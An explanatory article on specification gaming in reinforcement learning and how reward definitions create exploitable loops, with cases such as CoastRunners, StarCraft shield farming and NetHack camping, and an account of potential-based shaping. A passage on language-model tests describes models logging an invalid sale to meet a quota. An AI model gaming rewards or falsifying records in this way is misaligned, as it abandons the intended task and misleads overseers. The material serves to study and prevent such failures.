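# How the exact definition of a reward measure enables specification gaming

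## Rewards, returns and what it means to game a specification

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program learns by trial and error to maximize a number called the reward. A designer writes the rule that computes this number, or trains a model to compute it, and hopes that a program that earns a high reward will also do the intended job. Sometimes the program finds a way to score highly without doing the job, which researchers call specification gaming. Whether such a way exists can depend on small choices in the rule, such as whether it gives reward for touching a marker or for making progress, and whether it subtracts reward for going backwards.

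### An agent on a small track

The learning program is the agent, and everything it acts on is the environment. Suppose the agent drives a toy car around a circular track of ten segments, with a painted marker at each boundary between segments. At each time step, the agent receives the state, here the car's segment and how far it has come since the start, and chooses an action, forward or back. The environment then moves the car and returns a reward, which is always a single number. The agent's rule for choosing an action in each state is its policy. One run from start to finish is an episode. If nothing else ends the episode, the designer ends it after a fixed number of steps, called the horizon, which is 24 for this track.

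Training does not try to make the reward of any one step large. It adjusts the policy to raise the return, which is the sum of the rewards over the episode:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + γ³r₄ + …

Here r₁ is the reward at the first step, r₂ the reward at the second, and so on. The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks a reward for each step of delay. If γ = 1, the return is the plain sum of the rewards. If γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 at the twelfth step adds only 10 × 0.9¹¹, or about 3.1, to the return measured from the first step. Discounting also keeps the return finite in tasks that never end. A reward of 1 at every step then adds up to 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 when γ is 0.9 and 100 when γ is 0.99. When outcomes depend on chance, the agent maximises the expected return, which is the average over many episodes.

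Suppose the designer wants the car to make progress round the track, and one of the ten segments is a hairpin that takes three steps, so a full lap takes twelve. The designer could define the reward as 1 for each marker touched, as 1 for each segment gained minus 1 for each segment lost, or as 10 for each completed lap. The table gives the undiscounted return under each rule for two policies, one that drives forward for all 24 steps and one that rocks back and forth across a single marker.

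| Rule | Driving forward | Rocking over one marker | What the rule pays for |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 per marker touched | 20 | 24 | contact with markers, in either direction |
| 1 per segment gained, −1 per segment lost | 20 | 0 | how far the car ends up from its start |
| 10 per lap completed | 20 | 0 | whole laps and nothing in between |

A designer who looked at one forward step would see no difference between the first two rules, since the car crosses a marker, gains a segment and earns 1 under both. Over 24 steps the rules differ, and the marker rule makes rocking the better policy because the rocking car never meets the hairpin. Even without the hairpin, rocking and the lap would tie under the marker rule, so training would not favor the lap. Rocking is a degenerate loop, a repeatable sequence of states that keeps earning reward without advancing the task.

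A reward is therefore usually easier to judge by its totals. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) review published reward functions for self-driving cars in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*. They reason about the score of a whole drive wherever they can, because they find its consequences easier to analyse than those of a per-step rule.

Engineers who train racing agents tend to use something like the distance rule. Fuchs, Song and colleagues (2020), in *Super-Human Performance in Gran Turismo Sport Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, wanted the shortest lap time in a realistic car simulator. Lap time is measured only once per lap, and it is hard to tell which steering movements improved it. So at each step they rewarded the agent for its progress along the centre line of the track. The agent beat the fastest human lap in all three settings. In one it took 75.913 seconds, against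 76.062 for the best of 52,303 players.

However, discounting weakened the incentive to brake, and policies trained on the progress reward alone did not brake at all, instead grinding along the walls in sharp curves. The researchers fixed this by penalizing wall contact in proportion to the square of the car's speed.

Later racing agents combine several reward terms. *A Super-human Vision-based Reinforcement Learning Agent for Autonomous Racing in Gran Turismo* (2024) also uses course progress as a proxy for lap time, and adds penalties for cutting corners and for abrupt steering. *Vision based driving agent for race car simulation environments* (2025) rewards progress at each step, adds a constant bonus for finishing the lap, and applies a penalty when an episode ends because the car went backwards.

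### Fitness in evolutionary search

Evolutionary search has no reward at each step, but it raises the same difficulty. The algorithm keeps a population of candidate designs, scores each one with a fitness measure, and breeds the next generation from the high scorers with some random variation. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018), a collection of first-hand accounts from the field, gives the example of a legged robot whose fitness is the distance it walks before it falls. The algorithm then breeds together the controllers that travelled furthest.

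Fitness plays nearly the same role as the return in reinforcement learning. Knox and colleagues point out that fitness may be just the mean score over a few trial runs, whereas reinforcement learning aims to maximize the expected return. This difference rarely matters when asking what a measure rewards, because both methods search for whatever makes a total large.

### Why designers reward something other than what they want

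The lap rule rewards what the designer wants, and it might work on a ten-segment track. But an agent can learn only from rewards it receives, and a new agent has to complete a lap by accident before it receives any. If the agent moves forward or back at random, and the hairpin adds no extra time, it gains a full lap in about 4 per cent of its 24-step episodes. If the track and the episode are both ten times longer, the chance falls below one in a billion.

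The computer game NetHack is a full-scale example. The player must descend through a dungeon, fetch an amulet and return to the surface, an achievement known as Ascension. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) explains that a program can easily detect Ascension, but agents reach it so rarely that it gives them no usable signal. Researchers therefore commonly train agents on the game's score, which goes up when the player kills monsters, collects gold or descends. In a 2021 competition, many of the high-scoring agents stayed in the early levels and killed monsters there over and over.

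Other goals occur often enough but are hard to express as a formula. Dharna and colleagues give the example of keeping a suitably polite tone in conversation. A goal can also take too long to check. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, imagine an office-cleaning robot whose real goal is for the user to be happy with the result after inspecting it closely for a few hours. Nobody can spend a few hours on every training example, so the designer uses a quicker check, such as whether any dirt is visible on the floor.

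In all these cases, the reward used in training is a proxy reward, which stands in for the true objective. The true objective is whatever the designer wants, whether or not it is written down. Often the designer keeps a reward for reaching the goal and adds smaller rewards along the way, called shaping rewards, to guide the agent towards it. Shaping rewards too can change which policy is best.

A proxy can track the true objective well until something optimises the proxy. This is Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who made the point about monetary policy in 1975. Its usual wording is "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Amodei and colleagues apply it to their cleaning robot. Under ordinary conditions, a robot that cleans more also uses more bleach, so bleach consumption looks like a fair measure of cleaning. But if the robot is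 rewarded for using bleach, pouring it down the drain becomes a good policy. The correlation held when the robot was using bleach to clean, and the new reward removes the reason to clean.

### Specification gaming and its other names

*Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) defines the term as behaviour that "satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome". A car that fails to learn is not gaming the specification, because its score is low. A car that finds an odd but faster line through the hairpin achieves the intended outcome if the designer wanted a fast lap, so it is not gaming the specification either. Krakovna and colleagues place the odd solutions that people admire and those that people complain about on one spectrum, and say that there is no objective way to tell them apart. The difference is whether the specification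 was right, which can be judged only by what the designer intended.

Specification gaming is also commonly called reward hacking, the name Amodei and colleagues used when they listed it among five practical research problems in AI safety. In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) note that some writers reserve "reward hacking" for gaming that happens during training, while others apply it to any exploited evaluation, including one that a trained model encounters in deployment. They count an action as gaming if the developers or users did not intend it and it scores highly on an evaluation function. They apply this test to language models working on tasks such as customer service and data entry.

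Some writers also draw finer divisions. *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests* (2025) first treats "reward hacking" and "specification gaming" as synonyms, then lists specification gaming as one of six kinds of reward hacking. The other five include reward tampering, in which the agent interferes with the mechanism that delivers the reward, and wireheading, in which it modifies its own processing of reward. Under one formal definition, a proxy is hackable if some change of policy can raise the proxy return while lowering the true return.

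Whether gaming counts as a failure depends on the purpose of the exercise. Krakovna and colleagues observe that an exploit is a good sign to someone testing a learning algorithm on a video game, because the algorithm found a way to raise the score, but shows a fault in the specification to someone who wants the task done. They infer that a weak algorithm may stay closer to what the designer intended, because it may never find the intricate solution that a slightly wrong reward permits, while a stronger one may find it. A reward definition may therefore have caused no trouble so far because the agents trained on it were weak.

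### Flawed measures and flawed environments

Gaming can arise from a flaw in the reward measure or in the environment where the agent acts. In NetHack, the environment works as intended but the score rewards the wrong thing, so the remedy is to reward something else. In other cases, the measure is reasonable but the environment allows behavior nobody foresaw. Lehman and colleagues recount how Karl Sims, in the 1990s, evolved virtual creatures to swim in simulated water. The simulator's crude calculation of motion produced errors at high speed. Some creatures exploited these errors by quickly twitching small body parts, which drove them through the water at unrealistic speeds. The goal was reasonable, so the simulator was what needed repair. Once Sims had patched this and similar bugs, creatures evolved that moved within the laws of physics.

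Dharna and colleagues sort their cases by this distinction, mainly because it shows what to repair, and they call the border "necessarily fuzzy". A case in Lehman and colleagues shows why. William Punch and a group of physicists used evolutionary search to look for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, with the physicists' own model of the forces between atoms as the fitness measure. The search put all the atoms at the same point, where the model assigned them a very low energy. The force model was the fitness measure as well as the physics of the simulated world, so the error belongs to both.

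Even where the measure and the environment are separate pieces of code, a measure can be sound in one environment and unsound in another. The marker rule on the toy track would do no harm if each marker disappeared permanently once the car touched it. Dharna and colleagues make the same point about CoastRunners, a boat-racing game in which an agent circled a lagoon hitting targets that kept reappearing. They think the agent would probably not have learned to go round in circles if the layout had been slightly different.

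Krakovna and colleagues go further and count both the reward and the training environment as parts of the task specification. They see a simulator bug as a false assumption by the designer, usually about something the designer never considered. They argue that the same can happen outside simulators. For example, a system that optimises road traffic might find a security hole in routing software that the system's designers had assumed was secure.

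"Gaming" and "hacking" are odd words for what the agent does if the fault lies in the specification. Knox and colleagues object that the terms "implicitly and unfairly blame the agent" for correctly optimising a flawed measure, and they prefer "loophole". Amodei and colleagues similarly argue that, for the agent, a bug in the reward code is part of how the environment works, and using it is as valid as any other strategy.

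The objection seems right for the toy car, which receives only a position and a number and cannot infer from either that the designer wanted it to complete laps. The objection is less clearly right for a language model that reads its instructions in words. In one of the tests by Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues, a model has to record confirmed sales on the last day of the quarter. The valid sales fall short of its quota, so it can reach the quota only by logging an invalid one, such as a sale made by somebody else. The model's emails contain enough to show that the sale is invalid, so a model that logs it anyway had information about the intended task that the car lacked.

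## Paying for events that can be repeated

The car that rocks across a single marker on the toy track is in the simplest kind of degenerate loop, in which the rule rewards an event that the agent can repeat. A loop that earns c every k steps earns about cH/k over an episode of H steps. If the intended task earns a fixed total R and then nothing more, the loop is the better policy once H is larger than kR/c. For example, a loop that earns 1 point every ten steps overtakes a task worth 50 points after 500 steps. If the task can also go on earning, as when a car drives lap after lap, the better policy is whichever earns more per step.

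A designer can close the loop in three ways. A once-only payment rewards an event the first time it occurs in an episode and never again, which puts a ceiling on the total. A net-change payment rewards a gain and takes back the same amount when the agent loses the gain. Safety-Gymnasium's *Race*, a task in which an agent travels to a goal, uses a payment of this kind:

r = (D_last − D_now)β

Here D_last and D_now are the distances to the goal before and after the step, and β is a constant. An agent that moves from 10 metres away to 9, back to 10, and then to 9 again receives β, −β and β. Without discounting, the rewards for the detour cancel out, and the return depends only on the agent's starting and final distances from the goal. The third way is to give the reward only when the whole task is complete. Each of these changes can remove some of the reward that an agent would learn from early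 in training, and the amount varies greatly from case to case.

### CoastRunners

CoastRunners is a computer game in which the player races a boat against other boats. Most people think the aim is to finish quickly and, if possible, first. But players score by hitting targets along the route, not by progressing around the course. *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), an OpenAI blog post by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, describes an agent that the company trained on this score. The researchers had assumed that a high score would mean a finished race, and had included the game in an internal benchmark for racing games.

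The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and repeatedly knock over three targets, timing its turns to hit each one just as it reappeared. It kept catching fire, crashing into other boats and going the wrong way along the track. Even so, it scored on average 20 per cent higher than human players, and higher than a boat could by completing the course in the normal way.

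This result depended on the timing and spacing of the targets as well as on the score rule. If each target takes τ seconds to reappear, three targets can give at most 3/τ hits per second, and the agent's timing suggests that it was close to that limit. A boat that follows the course reaches new targets at a rate that depends on its speed and the gaps between them. Circling is the better policy only if 3/τ is the higher rate and the three targets are close enough together for one circle to reach them all in time. The margin may have been small. If nearly all of the agent's score came from the lagoon, targets that took a quarter longer to reappear would have brought its score slightly below the human average. A designer could therefore have removed the loop without changing the score rule, by making the targets reappear more slowly, spreading them out or narrowing the lagoon.

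The smallest change to the score itself would be to reward each target only once per race. The agent could then earn only three rewards in the lagoon and would have to leave to earn more. This would slow learning because the agent would have to find its way out of the lagoon with no reward to guide it. Targets would also look the same whether or not they still gave a reward, so the agent would need either a memory or an added display to tell which were used up. Rewarding distance along the course, as the racing simulators do, avoids both problems and gives a reward at nearly every step, but it requires the boat's position on the course, which the game's score does not provide.

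OpenAI instead proposed changing where the reward comes from. An agent could imitate human players, nearly all of whom try to finish the race. People could rate some of its episodes, and the post suggests that a very small amount of such feedback might have been enough to stop the circling. An agent could also train on many similar games and infer that finishing is usually the point. Clark and Amodei cautioned that driving off the road has little consequence in many racing games, and an agent might wrongly assume the same in a setting where it matters a lot.

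### The same loop on eight squares

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) reduces CoastRunners to a boat race on a grid small enough to work through by hand. The agent moves one cell at a time, either up, down, left or right. In DeepMind's code for the paper, the track is a ring of eight cells around a central block. Only the four cells between the corners have arrows, which point clockwise. The boat starts in a corner, and an episode lasts 100 steps.

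Every step gives a reward of −1, and entering an arrow tile in the direction of its arrow adds 3. A full lap takes eight steps and enters four arrow tiles, so it earns 4 × 3 − 8 = 4, or half a point per step. If the boat instead moves back and forth between a corner and the next arrow tile clockwise, each round trip takes two steps and earns 3 − 2 = 1, also half a point per step. Both policies earn 50 over a whole episode.

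The lapping boat and the boat that goes back and forth have equal totals, and they also receive the same rewards in the same order: 2, −1, 2, −1 and so on. Their returns are therefore equal under any discount factor, and the agent has no reason to prefer the lap.

If ties between equally good moves are broken arbitrarily, the boat probably won't complete laps. In a corner, the best move is always clockwise. On an arrow tile, going forward and going back both give a reward of −1, and both lead to a corner from which the next step gives 2. A highest-scoring policy that chooses by position alone can therefore go either way on each of the four arrow tiles, so there are 2⁴ = 16 such policies. Only the policy that goes forward on all four tiles completes laps. Under the other fifteen, the boat sails to the first tile where it turns back, then moves back and forth between that tile and the previous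 corner for the rest of the episode.

Leike and colleagues also gave the environment a second measure, hidden from the agent, of how well it did what they wanted. For the boat race, this is clockwise motion minus anticlockwise motion. In the code, it is 100 for a boat that laps for the whole episode and 0 for one that goes back and forth from the start. They trained two algorithms, A2C and Rainbow, on the visible reward for a million steps each. A2C learns only from what its current policy does, while Rainbow also learns from stored experience of earlier policies. Both reached a high return but scored poorly on the hidden measure, because they went back and forth instead of completing the race.

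Leike and colleagues expected this result, since neither algorithm can learn that stepping back and forth is a less valid way to earn reward than going round. They trace the fault to the form of the reward rather than to the algorithms, because the reward is not derived from a potential function, which assigns a number to each state.

The table compares four ways of rewarding the boat for the arrows, all of which keep the penalty of 1 per step. The last column is for a boat that picks among the four moves at random, roughly as an untrained agent does.

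| Rule | Lapping for 100 steps | Back and forth for 100 steps | What a random boat receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 for each clockwise entry | 50 | 50 | about 13 payments per episode |
| The same, and −3 for backing out of an arrow tile | 50 | −100 | about 13 payments and 12 charges |
| 3 for the first clockwise entry to each arrow tile | −88 | −97 | at most 4 payments |
| 12 for each completed lap | 44 | −100 | a payment in about one episode in four |

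The second rule rewards net change, and it has almost no downside here. A lap earns the same reward as before, and the random boat gets as much information as under the original rule, though some of it now comes from penalties. The reward and the penalty must apply to the same boundary, crossed in opposite directions. A rule that gives 3 for entering an arrow tile clockwise and deducts 3 for entering one anticlockwise might seem symmetrical, but the loop would still earn reward, because the dithering boat backs out into a plain corner and never enters an arrow tile anticlockwise.

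Rewarding each arrow only once works less well. After one lap, the boat can earn no more arrow rewards, and every later step brings a penalty of 1 whatever it does. The designer could make the arrows give rewards again after the boat has entered all four, but the agent would then need to know which ones it had already used, and the picture of the grid does not show this. Rewarding completed laps doesn't require the agent to track arrows, but the random boat earns no lap reward in about three episodes out of four. That is tolerable on a ring of eight cells but would not be on a much longer one.

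### Shields that grow back

Agents can also repeatedly earn reward for damaging an opponent that heals. *The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge* (Samvelyan, Rashid and colleagues, 2019) introduced a set of small battles from the strategy game StarCraft II to test whether learning agents can cooperate. A separate agent controls each unit on one side and sees only what is near that unit. The game's built-in program controls the enemy. The true objective is to win as many battles as possible, but wins are rare at first, so the default reward also includes points for damage and kills.

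Units of the Protoss race have a shield that attackers must wear down before they can harm the unit's health. *Learning Individual Intrinsic Reward in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that the shield starts to regrow after the unit has been out of combat for a set time. Mikayel Samvelyan told Dharna and colleagues that the agents learned to exploit this by holding off when they could have killed a Protoss unit, letting its shield recover, and then shooting the shield down again.

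Published figures can be used to estimate how much repeatable events can earn. *Wolfpack Adversarial Attack for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a version of the reward in which the team earns 10 for each kill and 200 for a win, in addition to the reward for damage. *Value-based CTDE Methods in Symmetric Two-team Markov Game* (2022) states that a Zealot, a Protoss unit that fights at close range, has 100 hit points and 50 shield points. Suppose the enemy has three Zealots and each point of health or shield removed earns 1. A straightforward win then earns 450 for damage, 30 for kills and 200 for the victory, a total of 680.

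Each time a Zealot's shield regrows fully and the team shoots it off again, the team earns another 50 points. A team that kills two Zealots and attacks only the third one's shield gives up 310 points, which it recovers by shooting off seven regrown shields. If the team is strong enough, the best policy under this rule is to keep shooting off the last Zealot's shield until time has almost run out, and then win. Because the team still wins, a designer who checked only the share of battles won would not notice this behavior.

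*SMAClite* (2023), a later paper that describes the benchmark, reports that the environment scales the reward so that a perfect battle should return 20, but that the total can go above 20 because health and shields regenerate. This suggests that regenerated points could still earn reward. A return above the supposed maximum is a useful warning that the agent is being rewarded for something more than once.

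If the reward measured net change, the team would lose a point for each point an enemy regained, so it would gain nothing by letting an enemy recover and then damaging it again. The reward would then be negative on some steps, whereas *Value-based CTDE Methods in Symmetric Two-team Markov Game* describes a reward that is never negative. It would also penalize the team for retreating, even though retreat is sometimes correct. Samvelyan and colleagues report that the best way for three Stalkers, which shoot from a distance, to beat three Zealots is to keep backing away while the Zealots give chase. If a Zealot's shield regrew during the chase, the agents would lose reward just as they were learning the right tactic.

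A once-only version would reward damage only when it brought an enemy's combined health and shield to a new low. It does not punish retreat, but shooting off a regrown shield would bring no reward until the total fell below the old low. An agent early in training, which often lets shields regrow, would therefore get little guidance.

Samvelyan and colleagues also offer the strictest rule, which gives a reward of 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and nothing else. Under this rule, an untrained team may lose every battle and so never get a better result. *Action Guidance*, a Weights & Biases report on agents for real-time strategy games, describes a related problem, in which too many episodes have no reward. Its main agent sometimes failed to learn a useful policy, and the researchers suspected that repeated updates on such episodes had made it settle on a policy too early.

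Healing can let an agent keep collecting reward from the same opponent, much as reappearing targets do in CoastRunners. MAgent2, a collection of large team battles, includes one where each hit removes 2 health points and each fighter regains 0.1 per turn. By default, hitting an opponent adds 0.2 to the agent's reward, while each attack subtracts 0.1 and each turn subtracts 0.005. An opponent needs 20 turns to regain the health lost to one hit. An agent that waits that long loses 0.1 in turn penalties and gains a net 0.1 from the next hit, so repeating the cycle adds nothing to its total reward. If fighters healed twice as fast, each cycle would add to the total.

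### Wins by somebody else

The other StarCraft case shows that rewarding an agent only at completion does not guarantee that it does the work. Jakob Foerster, another of the benchmark's creators, told Dharna and colleagues that rewards rose during training, which the team took to mean that the agents were learning to fight. When the researchers watched the battles, they saw the agents running out of the area where the learning program controlled them. Outside that area, StarCraft's built-in program took over again, and it was fairly good at fighting and won the battles for them.

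It is unclear which StarCraft exploit came first. Dharna and colleagues describe the out-of-bounds exploit as appearing after the researchers had patched the shield exploit, but Foerster's own account places it in the first experiments, which used no shaping rewards. Foerster's version makes the behavior easier to understand, since without rewards for damage an untrained agent can earn reward only by winning, and walking out of bounds is much easier to learn than coordinated fighting.

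The reward counted wins, and the wins were real. The agents were not collecting repeated rewards in a loop, so neither a once-only rule nor a net-change rule would have helped. The researchers changed the boundary so that the built-in program could no longer take over. They could also have changed the reward, for instance by rewarding a win only if the agents had stayed in control throughout. Either change removes the easy wins, and with them most of the reward that an unskilled team had been receiving, so training without shaping rewards becomes slow again. The published benchmark also limits the built-in program in another way. StarCraft units normally return fire without an order, but Samvelyan and colleagues switched this off for the learning side so that the agents would have to find tactics themselves.

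Rewarding damage can hinder learning even when no enemy shields regrow. In one battle, six Zealots face 24 smaller enemies and can win by first moving to a narrow passage, where the enemy cannot surround them. None of the three algorithms that Samvelyan and colleagues tested won this battle consistently. The agents stayed where they were and collected reward for "merely damaging the enemy units". The researchers attribute the failure to a lack of systematic exploration, which seems right, but the damage reward also let the agents collect reward without exploring.

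### Camping in NetHack

In NetHack, the repeatable event is killing a monster. *Insights From the NeurIPS 2021 NetHack Challenge* (Hambro, Mohanty et al., 2022) gives a fuller and somewhat different account of the competition in which many entries stayed in the early levels.

The organisers ranked entries first by the number of completed games, which was the true objective, then by median score, and used the mean score to settle any remaining ties. No entry came near to completing the game, so the first criterion never separated any entries and the score decided the ranking.

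Staying near the surface can earn the most points even if deeper levels offer more per turn, because a character who dies can't score any more. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a weak character earns 1 point per turn on the first level and has a 1 in 5,000 chance of dying each turn. It can expect about 5,000 points. On a deeper level with 3 points per turn but a 1 in 1,000 chance of dying each turn, it can expect only about 3,000. Hunger puts some limit on how long a character can stay near the surface. Hambro and colleagues think that staying there contributed to the many deaths from starvation, since a character who does not explore runs out of food.

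Using the median made caution more attractive. The competition rotated entries through all the game's starting characters, some much weaker than others. The winning entry scored more than 30,000 in about one in twenty of its games as a Valkyrie, a strong character, but a few excellent games barely move a median. Teams had more to gain by keeping the weak characters alive, and Hambro and colleagues link this incentive to the restriction to the top levels.

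Dharna and colleagues write that the agents "learned" to camp, which is only partly right. The three best entries overall were hand-written programs. The best entry in the neural network category was a hybrid, in which a network handled fighting and hand-written rules decided when to fight, eat or explore. Hambro and colleagues describe staying in the top levels as intentional, and say that many teams "indulged in" strategies that put a higher score ahead of going deeper. So people who understood that the aim was to complete the game did at least some of the optimising.

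Hambro and colleagues found that a higher score generally goes with better play. In a sample of 20,000 games that people had completed, the average score was 6.98 million, while the winning entry's median was 5,300. However, a player can complete the game with as few as 12,200 points, and some experts deliberately aim for a low score. The score is therefore a reasonable sign of skill among people who are trying to finish the game, but a poor one among programs designed to maximize it.

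For future competitions, Hambro and colleagues suggest recording achievements as checkpoints, as another NetHack tournament, Junethack, does. If each achievement counts once, camping soon stops earning reward. However, rewards would then be far apart. The dungeon has around 50 levels and a winning game can last hundreds of thousands of steps, so even a winning player rewarded for each new level would wait an average of 2,000 steps or more between rewards. Rewarding the first kill of each kind of monster would be a gentler change. It would preserve some early reward, and the first level would run out of new kinds fairly quickly.

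In *Up and Down the Abstraction Ladder* (2026), which tests language agents on NetHack, the reward at each step is the change in score since the previous step. Rewarding net change stops an agent from earning more by repeating an event only if the underlying quantity returns to its old value when the agent returns to its old position. The NetHack score keeps the points for every monster killed and does not fall when the player makes no progress, so an agent can keep collecting reward without advancing. The researchers still trained on the score because its frequent rewards are useful, but they also reported a separate measure of progress through the game.

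## Paying for progress without charging for retreat

Rewarding an agent for moving in the right direction can produce the same loops as rewarding it for targets or kills. In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. The goal was 1,000 metres from the start, according to *Path Following and Stabilisation of a Bicycle Model using a Reinforcement Learning Approach* (2024), a later paper on the same problem. An untrained rider has almost no chance of getting that far, so Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded the agent for driving towards the goal. They did not punish it for driving away. The agent rode in circles around its starting point, with a radius of 20 to 50 metres, and they observed that their reward function "actually rewarded" this.

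Suppose the agent earns a reward of 1 for every metre it moves closer to the goal and loses nothing for moving away. Each lap of a circle with a radius of 20 metres brings the bicycle about 40 metres closer and then takes it 40 metres away, so it earns about 40. Riding the 1,000 metres straight to the goal earns 1,000, but only once. The circling bicycle passes that total after about 25 laps, or a little over 3 kilometres. Riding straight earns about three times as much per metre as riding a circle of any size. Circling earns more in total only because it can continue indefinitely, so an agent that discounted reward by more than about 0.04 per cent per metre would do better to ride straight.

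The missing penalty may therefore not be the whole explanation. In the lecture slides *Shaping*, Parr (2024) suggests that an agent may prefer circles if turning towards the goal is risky, although Parr describes the extra reward as being for balancing rather than for approaching. An agent that has found a turn it can hold without falling has little reason to leave it if the turn also earns reward.

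Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, traced several well-known "bugs" of this kind to the form of the extra reward. Another of their cases was a soccer robot whose designers added a reward for touching the ball because goals are rare. In Parr's retelling, the robot "vibrates" beside the ball, touching it repeatedly, and never tries to score. Each touch is rewarded as progress, and the robot loses nothing when it breaks contact.

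### A circle of four moves

A loop of four moves is a simple version of the bicycle's circle. The first two moves bring the agent closer to the goal, and the next two take it back to where it began. The designer subtracts 1 from the reward for every move, to encourage speed. The designer also adds 3 for each move toward the goal, and may or may not subtract 3 for each move away from it.

| Move | No extra reward | 3 for approach | 3 for approach, −3 for retreat |
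|---|---|---|---|
| Closer | −1 | 2 | 2 |
| Closer | −1 | 2 | 2 |
| Away | −1 | −1 | −4 |
| Away | −1 | −1 | −4 |
| Whole circle | −4 | 2 | −4 |

If the reward counts only approach, the agent gains 2 per lap for as long as it keeps circling. If the reward also penalizes retreat, the agent loses 4 per lap, the same as before the designer added anything.

In *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a set of slides on the paper by Ng and colleagues, Klassen (2016) applies the same numbers to a short path. The agent makes three forward moves, then a fourth that reaches the goal and earns 100. Going straight there earns 3 × 2 + 100 = 106, with or without the penalty for retreating. Without the penalty, each pair of steps forward and back adds 1. An agent that repeats this for 200 steps before finishing earns 206, so its best plan is to delay reaching the goal.

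A smaller penalty for retreat would also have stopped this particular circle. If each retreat deducts c, the circle nets 2 − 2c, so any penalty above 1 is enough. But that threshold depends on how much each move deducts. If each move deducted 0.1 instead of 1, the circle would still net a positive reward until the retreat penalty reached 2.8. If the penalty is too large, it discourages useful retreats. At 5 per retreat, an agent that has to back away from the goal to get round an obstacle loses 2 for each step it retraces, and it may choose a worse route that never backs away. Only a penalty equal to the reward for progress leaves the comparison between routes unchanged.

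### Potential-based shaping

Ng and colleagues turned the matched charge into a general rule. The designer assigns a number Φ(s), the potential, to each state s. The potential might be the distance to the goal with a minus sign in front, so that it rises as the agent gets closer. Each time the agent moves from a state s to a state s′, the designer adds this to the ordinary reward:

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

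In the circle of four moves, γ is 1 and the four positions have potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 3.

The extra rewards cancel when the agent adds them up. Over three steps, their discounted sum is:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] = γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀)

The potential of each intermediate state appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, at the same discount, so the two terms cancel. After N steps, only γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀) remains. The same cancellation occurs when a language model is rewarded for the change in a score from one step of its reasoning to the next. *Calculus on MDPs* (Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave, 2022) develops the comparison with physics that the word "potential" suggests. The gravitational potential energy a walker gains depends on the heights at the start and end of the walk, not on the path between them.

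It is easy to leave out the γ in F, and Parr notes that people sometimes do. The plain difference then contains something extra:

Φ(s′) − Φ(s) = [γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)] + (1 − γ)Φ(s′)

The part in brackets cancels as before. The remainder gives the agent a small reward at every step for being in a state with a high potential. In the circle of four moves with γ = 0.9, the plain differences are 3, 3, −3 and −3. Their discounted sum is 3 + 2.7 − 2.43 − 2.187 = 1.083, because the positive rewards come first and are discounted less. When the next state's potential is multiplied by γ, the four rewards are 2.7, 2.4, −3.3 and −3, and their discounted sum is exactly 0.

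### Why the best policy stays the best

If episodes never end, γ is below 1, and the potentials are bounded, the end term γᴺΦ(s_N) shrinks to zero as N grows. Every run from the starting state s₀ then earns its old return minus Φ(s₀). The agent does not choose its starting state, so every policy's return changes by the same amount and the policies keep their order. A policy that fell 5 points short of the best one before shaping still falls 5 points short afterwards.

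A second proof, which Klassen sets out, works decision by decision. Let Q*(s, a) be the expected return if the agent takes action a in state s and then acts as well as possible. It satisfies the Bellman equation, which ties the value of an action to the value of what comes next:

Q*(s, a) = E[R + γ max Q*(s′, a′)]

Here R is the ordinary reward, E is the average over the states s′ that may follow, and the maximum is over the next action a′. Now subtract Φ(s) from both sides, and add and subtract γΦ(s′) inside the brackets:

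Q*(s, a) − Φ(s) = E[R + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max (Q*(s′, a′) − Φ(s′))]

This is the Bellman equation for the shaped reward R + F, with Q* − Φ in place of Q*. Shaping therefore lowers the value of every action in a state by the same amount, Φ(s), so the best action does not change.

Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, reaches the same result through visit counts. A policy's visit count for a state and action is the expected discounted number of times the policy takes that action in that state. If episodes never end, an agent that enters a state must also leave it, so each visit adds the state's potential on arrival and subtracts it on departure. Only the potential of the starting states remains, and no policy can affect that. Grześ recalls that before researchers had the theory, their agents gained reward by repeatedly returning to a rewarded area "when departures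 were not penalised".

Because the gains and losses cancel, penalizing retreat is also less of a problem when retreat is the right move. A soccer robot that earns 1 for gaining the ball must lose 1 when it shoots, but this loss only takes back the earlier reward. If the robot gains the ball, shoots and scores, its total reward is the full value of the goal, while a vibrating robot that repeatedly touches and releases the ball earns nothing overall. The loss can still discourage shooting early in training, before the robot has learned that a shot may lead to a goal.

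### In what sense the form is necessary

Ng and colleagues also proved that, apart from multiplying the whole reward by a positive number, any change that lacks the potential-based form may make a worse policy optimal "unless further assumptions are made" about the environment. Each such change alters the best policy in some environment, though not necessarily in the designer's own. In the circle of four moves, a penalty of 2 for retreat doesn't match the reward of 3 for progress, but the agent would still lose 2 per lap by circling, so it heads for the goal. The mismatch causes harm only if something else changes, such as the penalty for each step.

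The original proof assumes that the designer knows nothing about how actions move the agent, so any state might lead to any other. Designers usually know more, for example that an agent on a grid can't jump from one corner to the opposite one. Jenner and colleagues showed that such knowledge often gives the designer no extra freedom. Their result requires only that, wherever a state has two possible successors, the environment might let the agent choose between them. A designer who knows that the world is a grid but not where its walls are must still use a potential to be sure of preserving the best policies.

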